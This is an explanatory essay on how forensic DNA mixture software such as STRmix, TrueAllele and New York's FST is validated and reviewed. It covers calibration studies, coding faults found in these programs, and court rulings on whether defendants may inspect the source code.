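Validation studies can be large. For *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022) made mixtures of DNA from two to five people and ran more than 2,600 analyses on over 280 profiles.

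Roth objects that such studies have no true ratio to compare a result with. That is correct for any single result, but a large set of results allows a partial check, called calibration. If a program's ratios are right on average, people who did not contribute to a mixture should get a ratio of 1,000 or more in at most one test in 1,000. A study by Riman and colleagues, which Butler and colleagues summarise, compared mixtures with non-contributors about 57,000 times in each of three laboratories. That is enough to check ratios in the thousands. Checking a ratio of a billion this way would take more than a billion tests, though statistical shortcuts can reduce the number. So nobody has directly tested a figure like Wakefield's 170 quintillion, and confidence in it depends largely on the model.

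In the Riman study, three laboratories ran STRmix on identical input files from 265 profiles, and more than 92% of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. This agreement is reassuring about the randomness in the program, but it is not evidence that the ratios were right, because a shared error would have affected all three laboratories.

Comparing different programs can get around that problem. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues compared STRmix with EuroForMix, looked closely at some results that differed, and found a coding error in how EuroForMix handled stutter. EuroForMix is open source, so anyone could have read the faulty code, but the researchers found the error by following up the odd results. Reviewers have also found errors in forensic programs by reading the code. The two approaches work best together, because reviewers can use odd results to decide where in the code to look.

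### What official reviews concluded

PCAST considered probabilistic genotyping a major improvement on human judgement, but found good evidence for only a narrow range of samples. In its view, published studies showed that some programs were valid for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA, provided there was enough DNA in total. The programs' developers had done most of these studies. The TrueAllele studies PCAST found had tested 7 and 17 different four-person mixtures, and the STRmix studies had tested 2 and 3. Validating an important diagnostic test in human genetics would typically require hundreds of samples.

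PCAST changed the range slightly in a January 2017 addendum. The DFS Science Advisory Board, which advises the District of Columbia's forensic laboratory, noted that the 20% minimum now applied to the person of interest. For example, if three people supplied 60%, 30% and 10% of the DNA, and the suspect may have supplied the 30%, the sample falls outside the original range but inside the revised one.

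PCAST expected the range to grow as laboratories published more, and the evidence has grown. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that a study of 2,825 mixtures, pooled from validation work at 31 laboratories, found that STRmix performed consistently across different test kits, instruments and proportions of DNA. A defence lawyer who relied only on the 2016 limits today would ignore a good deal of later evidence.

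NIST also looked at whether an outsider could check the evidence. The main finding of its draft review, published in June 2021, was that there was "not enough publicly available data" for an external and independent assessment of how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is. The final version by Butler and colleagues, published in December 2024, says instead that publicly accessible validation data "does not have the detail" for such an assessment, and mentions missing protocols, conditions and descriptions of the data. The complaint is now about the quality of what laboratories publish rather than the amount, but the practical result for a checker is much the same.

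The final review is also more cautious about what better data could achieve. Butler and colleagues had first hoped to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation in general. After public comments, they decided they could not do this for likelihood ratios, even with more detailed data, largely because no true likelihood ratio exists. They still called probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but said that its use in each case needs support from tests on known samples of similar complexity, and that whoever assesses the result needs access to those tests.

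That standard is hard for the defence to meet without help. Butler and colleagues found only 20 public summaries of internal validation from forensic laboratories, and these typically left out the individual ratios. NIST said when announcing the draft that laboratories withhold data partly to protect the privacy of the people whose DNA they used. Auditors visit laboratories, but they check whether the required kinds of study were done, not how well the method performed.

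Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data privately. Butler and colleagues declined, because readers would then just have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. That was reasonable for a review of the public evidence, but private inspection could still help a defendant, who needs an answer about one sample rather than the whole field.

### When programs disagree

Different programs often give different ratios for the same sample, but many of the differences have no practical effect. Adamowicz and colleagues ran 27 samples through both MaSTR and EuroForMix. For one three-person mixture, MaSTR's ratio was almost a trillion times larger than EuroForMix's. But EuroForMix's ratio was still about 66 quadrillion, so a jury would be unlikely to treat the two differently.

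Differences matter much more when one program favours inclusion and another does not. Butler and colleagues report that Greenspoon and colleagues made 152 comparisons between STRmix and TrueAllele on mock evidence in 2024. The two likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 in about half of the comparisons, and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in about a quarter. Greenspoon and colleagues judged that only 14 of the 152 differences might affect a conclusion about whether somebody had contributed. In one extreme disagreement, over the same person and the same four-person mixture, TrueAllele favoured exclusion by a factor of more than 10 million, while STRmix favoured inclusion by a factor of more than 1 million. The main causes were differences in how the two programs handle missing alleles and stutter.

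PCAST mentions a 2016 New York murder prosecution in which the two programs also led to different conclusions, this time about whether a faint mixture from the victim's fingernail included the DNA of the defendant, a man named Hillary. The judge did not allow the DNA evidence against him.

Two DNA mixture programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave very different results in a federal drug case in California. The defendant had asked for DNA tests on two drug packages, and both turned out to carry two-person mixtures. Thompson (2023) reports in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* that both programs favoured the explanation that the defendant had not contributed to one of the mixtures. STRmix favoured it by a factor of 24, and TrueAllele by a factor of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

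Thompson compared the results locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in modelling, thresholds and estimated mixture proportions, and to what he considered an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. He concluded that such programs' results rest on many assumptions that experts can contest, and that developers and laboratories should test the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

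TrueAllele's developer disagreed with much of this. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in *Commentary on* Thompson's article, said that the procedure he called ad hoc came from a validation study, and that the gap arose because the two programs had received different data. TrueAllele used 210 peaks. STRmix used only 24, because the laboratory's threshold was 40 RFU. Perlin and his co-authors reran STRmix with other thresholds, and their results included these:

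| Threshold | Peaks used | Factor by which STRmix favoured non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 RFU | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 RFU (as reported in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 RFU | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 RFU | 54 | 4.8 million |

They argued that STRmix gives about the same answer as TrueAllele when it has more data. The figures mostly support this, although the result was weaker at 10 RFU than at 20 RFU, even with more peaks included.

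Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024), including John Buckleton, who helped to develop STRmix, replied to the same article in *Commentary On*. They agreed that the two programs give closer results when their inputs are more similar. But they thought it pointless and potentially dangerous to vary the threshold in casework, as Thompson had suggested, because the analyst would end up with several ratios and no proper way to choose between them. They thought the threshold should depend only on whether the smaller peaks are reliable data. They also objected to reporting separate results for two and three contributors, and preferred a single result that allows for uncertainty about the number.

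This is a good argument against choosing a threshold for the ratio it produces, but a much weaker one against telling the court how much the threshold matters. In this case, lowering it by 20 RFU changed the result from 24 to more than 30 million, and a court should know that even if the laboratory had good reasons for its choice. Both replies explain the disagreement well, but they do not refute Thompson's broader point, because the threshold is one of the contestable assumptions he was writing about. The comparison also cannot show which program was closer to the truth, because nobody knows for certain whose DNA was on the package.

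The result helped the defendant. The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge and offered a plea agreement, which the court accepted. TrueAllele had also helped Lydell Grant, so this software can help defendants as well as prosecutors. But the choice of program and threshold can matter just as much to a defendant trying to clear his name. On the verbal scale adopted by the US Department of Justice, a factor of 24 is only "limited support", while anything above 1 million is "very strong support". If the man in the drug case had received only the STRmix report, he could not have known how much stronger the evidence in his favour might be.

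## What have independent reviews of forensic source code found?

Outside experts have read the source code of only a few forensic programs, with mixed results. In New York, a reviewer found that the city's DNA software discarded some data under a rule the laboratory had not disclosed. Three inspections of STRmix missed faults that its users and developers found in other ways. In New Jersey, after experts examined the code of a breath-testing device, a court ordered corrections but did not reject the device.

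### New York's undisclosed rule

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner built its own DNA mixture program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011 onwards. FST is simpler than STRmix or TrueAllele. It uses which alleles are present but not the heights of their peaks, and it estimates drop-out from the total amount of DNA. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory refused for more than five years to let defence experts examine the program, even under a protective order. The laboratory shared FST with two outside scientists around 2014, but neither could install it.

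The first review came in a federal gun case. Police had found two guns in the Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant. She ordered the laboratory to hand it over, but barred the defence from discussing it publicly. Nathaniel Adams, the computer scientist who also reviewed STRmix, examined the code for Johnson. He wrote that the correctness of FST's behaviour "should be seriously questioned", according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

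Adams found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. At each locus, it adds up the frequencies of the alleles in the sample. If the total is at least 97% in any one of four population groups, FST leaves that locus out, which has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Both sides agree on this. Buckleton and Curran, who both later testified in FST's defence, describe the rule in much the same way in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (2020).

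When the alleles in a sample account for 97% of the copies in the population at a locus, almost anyone would match there, so a match means little. A mismatch is rare, however, and can be good evidence that the person did not contribute to the sample. Suppose the other loci give a combined ratio of 20 and this one gives 0.02. The full result is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, which slightly favours the defendant. If FST drops the locus, the result is 20, which favours the prosecution. FST's reports did not show when a locus had been dropped.

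*People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), a ruling in a Brooklyn murder case, summarises testimony giving the laboratory's account of how the rule came about. The laboratory began using FST in casework on 7 April 2011. The next day it produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because probabilities cannot be negative. A programmer making unrelated changes, some of them cosmetic, had accidentally deleted a few words from a line of code, so FST was using the wrong drop-out rates for some amounts of DNA. Adele Mitchell, who helped to lead the project, told colleagues to stop using FST and warned that they might have to recall some results. The laboratory then restored the earlier code and added the 97% rule to prevent negative ratios. John Buckleton, the STRmix developer, testified for the prosecution that the rule probably had not fixed the problem, and that the other changes had.

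Before using FST again, the laboratory reran some of its validation samples and compared the new version's results with the profiles of 1,246 non-contributors. It did not repeat the full validation or tell the state commission, which had approved FST a few months earlier, about the change. Eugene Lien, an assistant director, said in a 2017 affidavit that the laboratory had not needed to tell the commission because the change did not affect FST's method.

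### How much the rule changed

*Opening the Black Box*, a 2018 article for defence lawyers by Lacambra, Matthews and Walsh, described the function as "tending to overestimate the likelihood of guilt". The Markup used nearly the same words in 2021. In 2019 Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, published the first measurements of the function's effect. They made a copy of FST with the function switched off and ran both versions on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The function removed data from 104 of them.

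The researchers compared every mixture with its known contributors, and 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors each. They concluded that the rule skewed results towards exclusion for real contributors and towards inclusion for non-contributors. They based this on plots of the individual ratios. But the paper also has tables of the verbal labels that the laboratory attaches to ratios, such as "limited" or "strong" support. Adding up the changes in those tables gives a different picture for non-contributors:

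| Effect of switching the rule on | Known contributors (1,245 comparisons) | Non-contributors (28,000 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Label moved towards inclusion | 12 | 43 |
| Label moved towards exclusion | 24 | 73 |
| Result newly favoured inclusion | 1 | 5 |
| Result changed from inclusion to exclusion | 3 | 5 |

(The paper's text gives four, not five, for the last figure in the table.) With or without the rule, 23 of the 28,000 comparisons wrongly favoured inclusion. The plots and the tables can both be right, because every ratio below 1 in 1,000 gets the same label, and many ratios could therefore rise without changing label. But such a rise would make little difference to a defendant. The label changes fit better with Buckleton's testimony that the rule affected the prosecution and defence about equally, and they do not support the claim that FST generally overestimated guilt.

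The rule could still matter a great deal in a particular case. It changed five comparisons so that they pointed towards somebody whose DNA was not in the mixture, and a defendant in that position would have had no way to find out that the rule had affected the result. Buckleton found that the rule had not applied to the data in the *Burrus* case, but he could check this only because the rule was public by then.

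### The laboratory's defence

The two sides disagree about how the rule came to light. In their Pickett brief, *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, New Jersey prosecutors Suarez and Elson quote a 2020 article by Buckleton and three co-authors, which called the function "minor and largely innocuous" and said it had been rediscovered by testing and then confirmed in the code. Matthews and colleagues write that defence experts discovered it during the code review. Craig O'Connor, an assistant director at the laboratory who testified for the prosecution in *Burrus*, had the same understanding. The account by Matthews and colleagues is probably the better evidence, since Adams, one of the paper's authors, did the review. In either case, outsiders could not have tested the program, because the laboratory would not give it to them.

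They also disagree about whether the laboratory hid the rule. A comment above the function in the published code explains what it does, so the programmers did not try to hide it from anyone who could read the code. Buckleton testified that he understood from a conversation with Mitchell that a description of the rule was left out of the published validation paper during editing, which he found plausible. That would explain the omission from the paper, but not why the laboratory failed to tell the commission about the rule in 2011.

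O'Connor said the laboratory's own checks had shown, as the 2019 study later did, that ratios could go slightly up or down and that the vast majority of non-contributors stayed well below 1. When defence organisations complained to the state's inspector general in 2017, a panel of scientists that advises the commission found no merit in the complaint but did not decide whether the 97% rule was a material change to the software. The inspector general then declined to investigate. Suarez and Elson attribute that decision to the evidence in the laboratory's favour, but the inspector general's letter, which they reproduce, gives no reasons.

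Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 after ProPublica asked her to. The laboratory did not oppose the request, and ProPublica published the code. By then the laboratory had moved new cases to STRmix, keeping FST for comparisons with older samples. O'Connor testified that it switched because the national DNA database had begun to require more loci, and the laboratory did not want to spend the time and money revalidating FST for a new test kit. In *People v. Thompson* (2019), a New York judge excluded FST results but acknowledged that most of the state's trial judges had admitted them.

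### The faults in STRmix

STRmix's developers offer defence experts access to the code under a non-disclosure agreement. In a public statement about the Pickett case, they said that they supported Pickett's right to confront the witnesses against him, but that several briefs on his side had misdescribed STRmix's faults (STRmix, 2021). By then, outsiders had inspected the code three times and found no fault that affected the program's performance. The developers now know that the code did contain such faults at the time, and that they occasionally caused small changes to the likelihood ratio.

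The statement lists how people found all 14 of the coding faults then known in released versions:

| How the fault came to light | Found by users | Found by the STRmix team |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual results in ordinary use | 2 | 1 |
| Separate calculation of intermediate results | 3 | 8 |
| Outside code review | 0 | 0 |

The best-known fault became public in March 2015, when an Australian newspaper, the Courier Mail, reported that it had affected criminal cases in Queensland. Lacambra and colleagues say that "independent researchers" found errors that created false results in 60 of 4,500 cases. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Upturn, Inc. in Support of Movant-Appellant*, which Singer and Albert wrote for a non-profit that supported Pickett, says that "investigators" encountered the error and that it produced incorrect results in at least 60 cases.

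STRmix says that the laboratory's own analysts noticed the fault while using the program. They reissued 24 witness statements, all before the cases came to court, some with a slightly different ratio and some with the same one. Some ratios stayed the same because Australian laboratories report anything above 100 billion as 100 billion. STRmix quotes the Courier Mail's article as saying that the ratios in the original and replacement statements in one murder case appeared to be the same. STRmix also says that a review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found that the fault had occurred in only 22.

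Most of these details come from STRmix, which has an obvious interest in playing the fault down. But they are specific, and the critics cite the same newspaper article for their larger claims. Even in a brief supporting Pickett, which STRmix quotes, the computer scientists Heimdahl and Matthews distinguished between 60 affected cases and 24 that needed new ratios. The claims that researchers found the fault and that it produced 60 false results therefore look wrong. The evidence that no defendant suffered is less complete, because a ratio can influence a decision to plead guilty before trial.

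Sources also disagree about what Adams found in STRmix's code. A Washington court wrote that he had identified potential issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". That goes further than the testimony STRmix quotes, in which Adams said only that he had learned things from the code that he could not have learned elsewhere, and that they were important for understanding how STRmix worked. But the lawyer had asked Adams to answer without breaching his agreement with STRmix, so the testimony may understate what he found.

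### The Alcotest breathalyser

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court compelled Draeger, the maker of the Alcotest 7110 breath-testing device, to release the device's source code to defence experts, as Singer and Albert recount. The court held that the device was generally reliable and did not throw out every Alcotest result, but it attached conditions. One was that Draeger correct a programming error that could affect the reported result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The device needs a third sample only when the first two do not agree closely enough, so most tests would not have exposed the error.

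### What code review adds to validation

Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) told a federal court that evaluating software requires full access to runnable source code and the related documentation. Black-box tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, and Lacambra and colleagues argue that reading code can reveal errors a tester would be unlikely to guess.

Validation also applies only to the version tested. Singer and Albert point out that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. FST shows that this risk is real, because the accidental deletion that produced the negative ratio and the decision to add the 97% rule both came after the laboratory had completed its validation.

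Many forensic scientists take the opposite view. In 2016 a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, whose members included Buckleton, said that reading source code was not "a useful fact-finding measure in a legal setting", because rigorous validation should reveal coding errors. Buckleton testified in *Burrus* that he had never seen a code review find a fault, but had seen testing find a great many. In a 2020 article, he and his co-authors wrote that they knew of no documented example of a review finding one, though the Alcotest error appears to be one. The geneticist Bruce Budowle has argued that nearly all software contains errors, so the important questions are how much they matter and whether the developer has ways to detect them and corrects them.

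When a program analyzes a DNA mixture, only an impossible result, such as FST's negative ratio, is obviously wrong. Suarez and Elson compare validating such a program to typing in Microsoft Word and seeing whether the right words appear. The comparison is poor because a typist already knows which words should appear.

STRmix's record is better evidence for testing, but it does not compare testing and code review fairly. Its developers and users have run the program constantly for years, while outsiders had inspected the code only three times. The list of faults also cannot include those that nobody has found. People found 11 of the 14 known faults by calculating an intermediate result separately and comparing it with the program's. This check does not require reading the code, but it goes further than black-box testing of the final ratio, and a defence expert who receives only that ratio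 cannot do it.

The FST case does not prove that code review is necessary either. The 97% rule was a deliberate choice that the laboratory knew about, so a public log of changes would have revealed it without anyone reading the code. An outsider with a working copy of FST could also have calculated the ratio at each locus from the published method and noticed that some loci were missing. But the defence had neither a log nor a copy, so it took a court order for the code to reveal the rule. Having the code also let researchers switch the rule off and measure its effect, which produced the evidence that it was less one-sided than critics had claimed.

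There have been so few code reviews that it is hard to say how often one would find something important. FST has more than 30,000 lines of code, and Lacambra and colleagues say that Adams could examine it only superficially in his first review. He still cannot discuss what he saw in STRmix. The cases support the conclusion that code review sometimes finds problems that validation has missed, especially where a program departs from its published description. Testing has a better record of finding calculation errors.

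Code review is likely to reveal less about AI systems that learn from data. Lacambra and colleagues describe an image classifier that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It had learned to look for snow, because the wolves in its training photographs were standing in it. The fault was not in any line of code, and the classifier still did well on the test photographs because they came from the same collection. To find the fault, a checker would have needed to see the training data or try a photograph of a dog in the snow.

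## When do courts let the defence inspect the software, and on what terms?

American courts have mostly refused to make Cybergenetics show defendants the source code of TrueAllele, even under a protective order. The company's own list, *TrueAllele® Source Code*, covers 24 state cases. Courts ultimately refused access in 14 of them, most recently in Georgia in February 2026, and ordered it in two. In the other eight, judges discussed the code while deciding whether to admit the results.

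One of the two orders for access came in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case. A federal appeals court took nearly the opposite view in *United States v. Anderson* in March 2026. The two courts had similar evidence about TrueAllele but were answering partly different questions.

### New Jersey orders access

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken. The state laboratory could link Pickett to the mask by ordinary methods, but the samples from the gun were too poor for it to interpret. TrueAllele linked him to both the mask and the gun, and did not link Ferrara to anything.

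New Jersey's test for admitting scientific evidence at the time was whether scientists in the field generally accepted the method. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the code and the records of how the company had developed and tested it. The trial judge, Patrick Arre, refused in June 2020. He noted that the prosecution was willing to let a defence expert look at the code at its office and take notes.

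The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reversed that decision. It held that when the prosecution relies on novel DNA software, the defendant is entitled to the source code and related documents under a protective order, as long as he first shows a "particularized need" for them. Judges must consider four factors:

| Factor | What counted in Pickett's favour |
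|---|---|
| Whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from experts | A 24-page declaration from Nathaniel Adams, and errors in other forensic programs |
| How specific the request is | It named the version used in the case, its supporting software, bug reports and test records |
| How the court can protect the developer's intellectual property | Both sides accepted that a protective order could do this |
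| Anything else particular to the case | A likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, whereas a blood sample can check a breath test |

The first two factors have some force. In an earlier case, the same court had set aside an order to disclose the algorithms used by a ballistics imaging device, because the record did not yet show that the defence experts needed them. But Pickett did not have to name a suspected error in TrueAllele. Adams could draw on general principles of software engineering and his work on other programs to explain what he needed. Kennedy and the Icelandic bankers had to say what they would find before they could look, and this approach partly avoids that problem.

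Some of the court's reasoning was weaker. It repeated the claim that outside analysts had discovered the STRmix fault by reading the code, then accepted a few pages later that testing had found it first. Its reasoning about TrueAllele's own record was stronger. Of 36 validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. None of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

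The court also looked at why 18 other courts had refused to order independent review of the code. Many had relied on a 2012 ruling in which a Pennsylvania court cited two published studies without mentioning that Perlin had taken part in both. The New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards". A long list of rulings is poor evidence that software works if the later judges mostly trusted the earlier ones.

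### Terms that made inspection useless

The prosecution and the defence disagreed over the conditions under which Pickett's expert could inspect the code, though the prosecution never flatly refused access. The trial court postponed argument at least seven times while the two sides tried to agree. Cybergenetics first offered an inspection under a non-disclosure agreement, and the prosecution later dropped some of the demands. After the appeal, Arre set the terms himself in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets*, dated 1 March 2021.

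| | Company's first offer | Prosecution's later offer | Defence's proposal | Judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Wherever and whenever the company chose | Prosecutor's office | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company | A secured offline computer at a lawyer's office or another agreed place |
| Notes and copies | Handwritten notes, which the company would keep | Handwritten notes, which the expert could keep | Notes, excerpts and screenshots | Limited paper printouts for reports and court papers, but no electronic copies |
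| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | Supervised | None specified | Watching allowed, but only to prevent copying |
| Penalty for a breach | $1,000,000, automatically | $1,000,000, automatically, even for negligence | Civil and criminal sanctions if wilful | No fixed sum |

Arguing against disclosure, Perlin told the court that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through it, at 2,000 hours a year. The New Jersey Appellate Division saw the code's density as a reason for disclosure, reasoning that an expert with a pen and a pad of paper could not meaningfully review it.

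The estimate assumes that the expert reads every line in order. A reviewer with the right tools would instead search for a particular part, such as the code that handles drop-out, and run it to see what it does. Adams wanted to compile and run TrueAllele for this reason. He also objected to a ban on email during the inspection, because he would need to consult biologists and statisticians. The company's terms would have ruled out most of what makes a large program manageable to review.

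The financial terms were even harder to accept. On top of the automatic $1,000,000 penalty, the prosecution wanted the defence to take out $3,000,000 of liability insurance and accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania's courts. Adams did not think any expert would take on that liability. The appeal judges knew of no case in which a court had imposed such rigid conditions. They compared the conditions with a model order that a federal court in California uses in patent disputes, which has no financial penalty even though the person inspecting the code may be working for a direct competitor.

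The defence proposed to keep the code confidential, use it only in Pickett's case and deny access to anyone with a commercial interest in a rival product. These restrictions would have addressed the company's most plausible worry.

Arre's eventual order was much closer to the defence's proposal than to the company's offer, though it had gaps. The code had to be searchable, but the section on source code did not mention running it. Arre seems to have adapted the order from the California model. The order barred anyone who saw the code from working on TrueAllele patent applications until two years after the case ended, and it referred to "the patents asserted in this action", although the case was a murder prosecution.

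It is doubtful that the order helped Pickett. Schwartz's *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* reports that the appeal court refused to reconsider its ruling on 2 March and that the state's Supreme Court put the case on hold two days later. Cybergenetics lists the prosecutors' motion to take the case to the Supreme Court, dated 22 March 2021, but no inspection or other event after it.

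The ruling had a quicker effect in Pennsylvania, where a federal judge quoted it three weeks later in *United States v. Ellis* when she ordered Cybergenetics to produce its code under a protective order (Ambrose, 2021). Defence experts then reviewed the code. Ellis pleaded guilty, so no appeal court ruled on the order, but one of the experts later testified for Hunter Anderson.

### A federal court admits the results without the code

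Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Anderson's ID and two loaded magazines. Anderson, who was on parole, was in the same bedroom. The police laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The trial judge admitted the result after a two-day hearing, with Perlin appearing for the prosecution and two experts for the defence. Anderson pleaded guilty to possessing the gun illegally but kept his right to appeal against the judge's decision to admit the result.

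In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), the appeal court upheld the decision. Federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is more likely than not to be reliable, which is a lower standard than whether its result is correct. They consider whether people can test the method, its error rate, the standards that govern it, peer review, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. If the evidence meets this standard, the other side can challenge it at trial.

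On testing, the defence had received far more than Pickett's lawyers were offered in the way of practical tools:

- the algorithm that guides TrueAllele's calculations
- a chance to use a computer running the program, with the DNA data from the case
- about 27,000 other DNA profiles from a university laboratory
- records of how the company had tested the software, and a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes

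Cybergenetics had also run the data from Anderson's case through five programs made by others, and all gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. This is probably the best evidence in the case, because a programming mistake in TrueAllele is unlikely to appear in five other programs. But the company chose and ran the comparison itself, and the programs could still share a mistaken assumption about DNA. Agreement on one sample also doesn't show that the programs would agree on the next defendant's sample.

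By this time there were 42 validation studies. Eight had been peer reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of them. New Jersey's judges had treated nearly the same record as a reason to open up the code. Bove thought the authorship mattered little because the peer reviewers were anonymous and independent. But peer reviewers normally assess a paper without rerunning the software. Although developers can test their own products honestly, peer review of their results does not replace testing by someone else.

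The error rate came from a 2014 study that Perlin conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory. It found false positives in 0.005% of comparisons, or one in 20,000, and Perlin estimated the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he put the chance of a false positive at about one in 146 trillion. That figure is an extrapolation, not a count of actual mistakes, and it excludes the chance that an analyst enters the wrong settings or that an unusual sample triggers a fault in the code. Bove answered that the defence could have looked for such problems by testing.

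The defence offered a general figure of six errors per 1,000 lines of code, the average Heimdahl and Matthews had used. Bove dismissed this as speculation because nobody had connected it to TrueAllele. He also thought the defence had little need for the code when it already had the algorithm, which the code only implements. This misses the point, because the defence wanted to check whether the code implements the algorithm correctly. The change log is a better answer, but it can list only the changes and faults the developer knows about.

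The expert who had reviewed TrueAllele's code in *Ellis* was a problem for Anderson's side because, although he would have liked more access than he got, he did not point to any specific fault at the hearing. Bove added that Anderson could have asked for relief from the *Ellis* protective order if the expert had seen something relevant. A lawyer could indeed have asked the judge to release the expert from his obligations for this purpose, but it is hard to make a persuasive request when the expert cannot say what he would reveal.

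### How far the two rulings conflict

The New Jersey judges were deciding what the defence could see before the reliability hearing ended, and their state's disclosure rules are unusually generous to defendants. Bove was deciding whether the government had shown enough at a completed hearing, and he wrote that such a hearing "is not a criminal discovery device". Under his opinion, a federal judge can still order disclosure by subpoena, as Ambrose did, though lower courts in the same region will probably be more reluctant to order it now.

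The courts disagreed about whose opinion matters. The New Jersey judges reasoned that TrueAllele combined several disciplines, so acceptance by forensic scientists was not enough if computer scientists had never had the chance to check it. Bove counted only specialists in forensic DNA, partly because almost every science now uses software and he saw no clear limit on which other experts to include. That is a reasonable worry about general acceptance as a legal test, but it does little to show that forensic scientists are qualified to find programming errors.

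In February 2023, New Jersey's Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test in criminal cases with one similar to the federal standard. The argument about computer scientists therefore matters less there, but *Pickett*'s point that a defendant needs the means to challenge the evidence still applies.

The quality of the hearing also matters. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that admitting STRmix results was an error that could have affected the outcome. Bove distinguished the case because the trial judge in *Russell* had held no hearing on reliability.

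### When access is not decisive

Paul Caneiro, accused of murdering a family of four in New Jersey, got access to STRmix's code without a fight like Pickett's. His lawyers challenged the DNA evidence in March 2022, the judge told the two sides to draft a protective order, and they agreed on one that August. The review took place in November 2022 and lasted three days, though one of his lawyers had expected it to take one. At the speed Perlin gave for reading TrueAllele's code, ten lines an hour, one person would read 240 lines in three eight-hour days.

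The prosecution then produced results from a newer version of STRmix. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the hearing should cover both versions, which required another protective order and another review in May 2024. Lemieux, who took over the case that year, heard twelve days of testimony and argument and received more than 180 exhibits. In March 2025, three years after the original challenge, he found STRmix reliable and admitted the evidence.

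The prosecution argued that the two reviews supported its case because they had found no faults beyond those on the developers' own list. The defence blamed this on the conditions of access. It also argued that software that can help send somebody to prison should meet the standards for safety-critical systems, where a mistake can cause catastrophic harm. STRmix, it said, had never gone through the independent checks such systems need. Lemieux was not persuaded, but he said the prosecution still had to prove STRmix reliable, even if the defence could not show otherwise. He also thought some of the samples might be open to vigorous cross-examination.

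Part of the delay arose not from secrecy but because the defence's expert reports were repeatedly late, and one planned expert never submitted a report. *Caneiro* suggests that a right to inspect code is much less useful without people who have time to use it, and that every new version can restart the inspection process.

A defendant can also challenge how a laboratory uses a program without challenging the code. Prosecutors in Minnesota accused Exavier Porter of shooting at the driver of an SUV. Almost two weeks after the shooting, cleaners found a pistol in an apartment that prosecutors linked to him. The state laboratory concluded that five people had left DNA on the gun, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of more than 100 billion in favour of Porter being one of them.

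Porter's expert, Cynthia Cale, compared the laboratory's own validation of STRmix with published standards. She questioned whether the laboratory had done enough to support its conclusions about this five-person mixture, and pointed out that the tests had used less than the target amount of DNA. She was also concerned that the analysis did not account for DNA shared between relatives. This could matter because a woman and two children had lived in the apartment, one of the children was apparently Porter's, and a child inherits half of a father's DNA. The laboratory had compared Porter with an unrelated stranger.

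In *State of Minnesota vs. Exavier Lloyd Porter*, King found Cale credible. She also found much of the laboratory witness's evidence credible, but called some of it misleading. In her 2024 memorandum, she wrote that a burger bar and an expensive steakhouse can both pass a hygiene inspection and still serve very different hamburgers. She explained that accreditation and validation help a judge decide whether to admit evidence but cannot replace that decision.

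Cale needed the laboratory's validation records, its procedures and the data from the case. These are usually less commercially sensitive than STRmix's source code, which would not have answered her questions.

### Testing or inspection?

The best argument for relying on tests is that they measure how often the program gives a misleading result, which is what the court most needs to know. Schwartz argues that the law does not require software to be infallible, and that the *Pickett* judges came close to demanding infallibility. An expert who finds a mistake in the code must still run the program to learn whether the mistake changes any results. If thousands of tests on realistic samples have gone well, the mistake may not matter.

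Schwartz also points out that defendants have used TrueAllele to win acquittals and exonerations, and asks why its reliability should become an issue only when prosecutors use it. The New Jersey Appellate Division had already answered this by saying that prosecutors would need to see the code just as much if a defendant relied on TrueAllele to prove his innocence.

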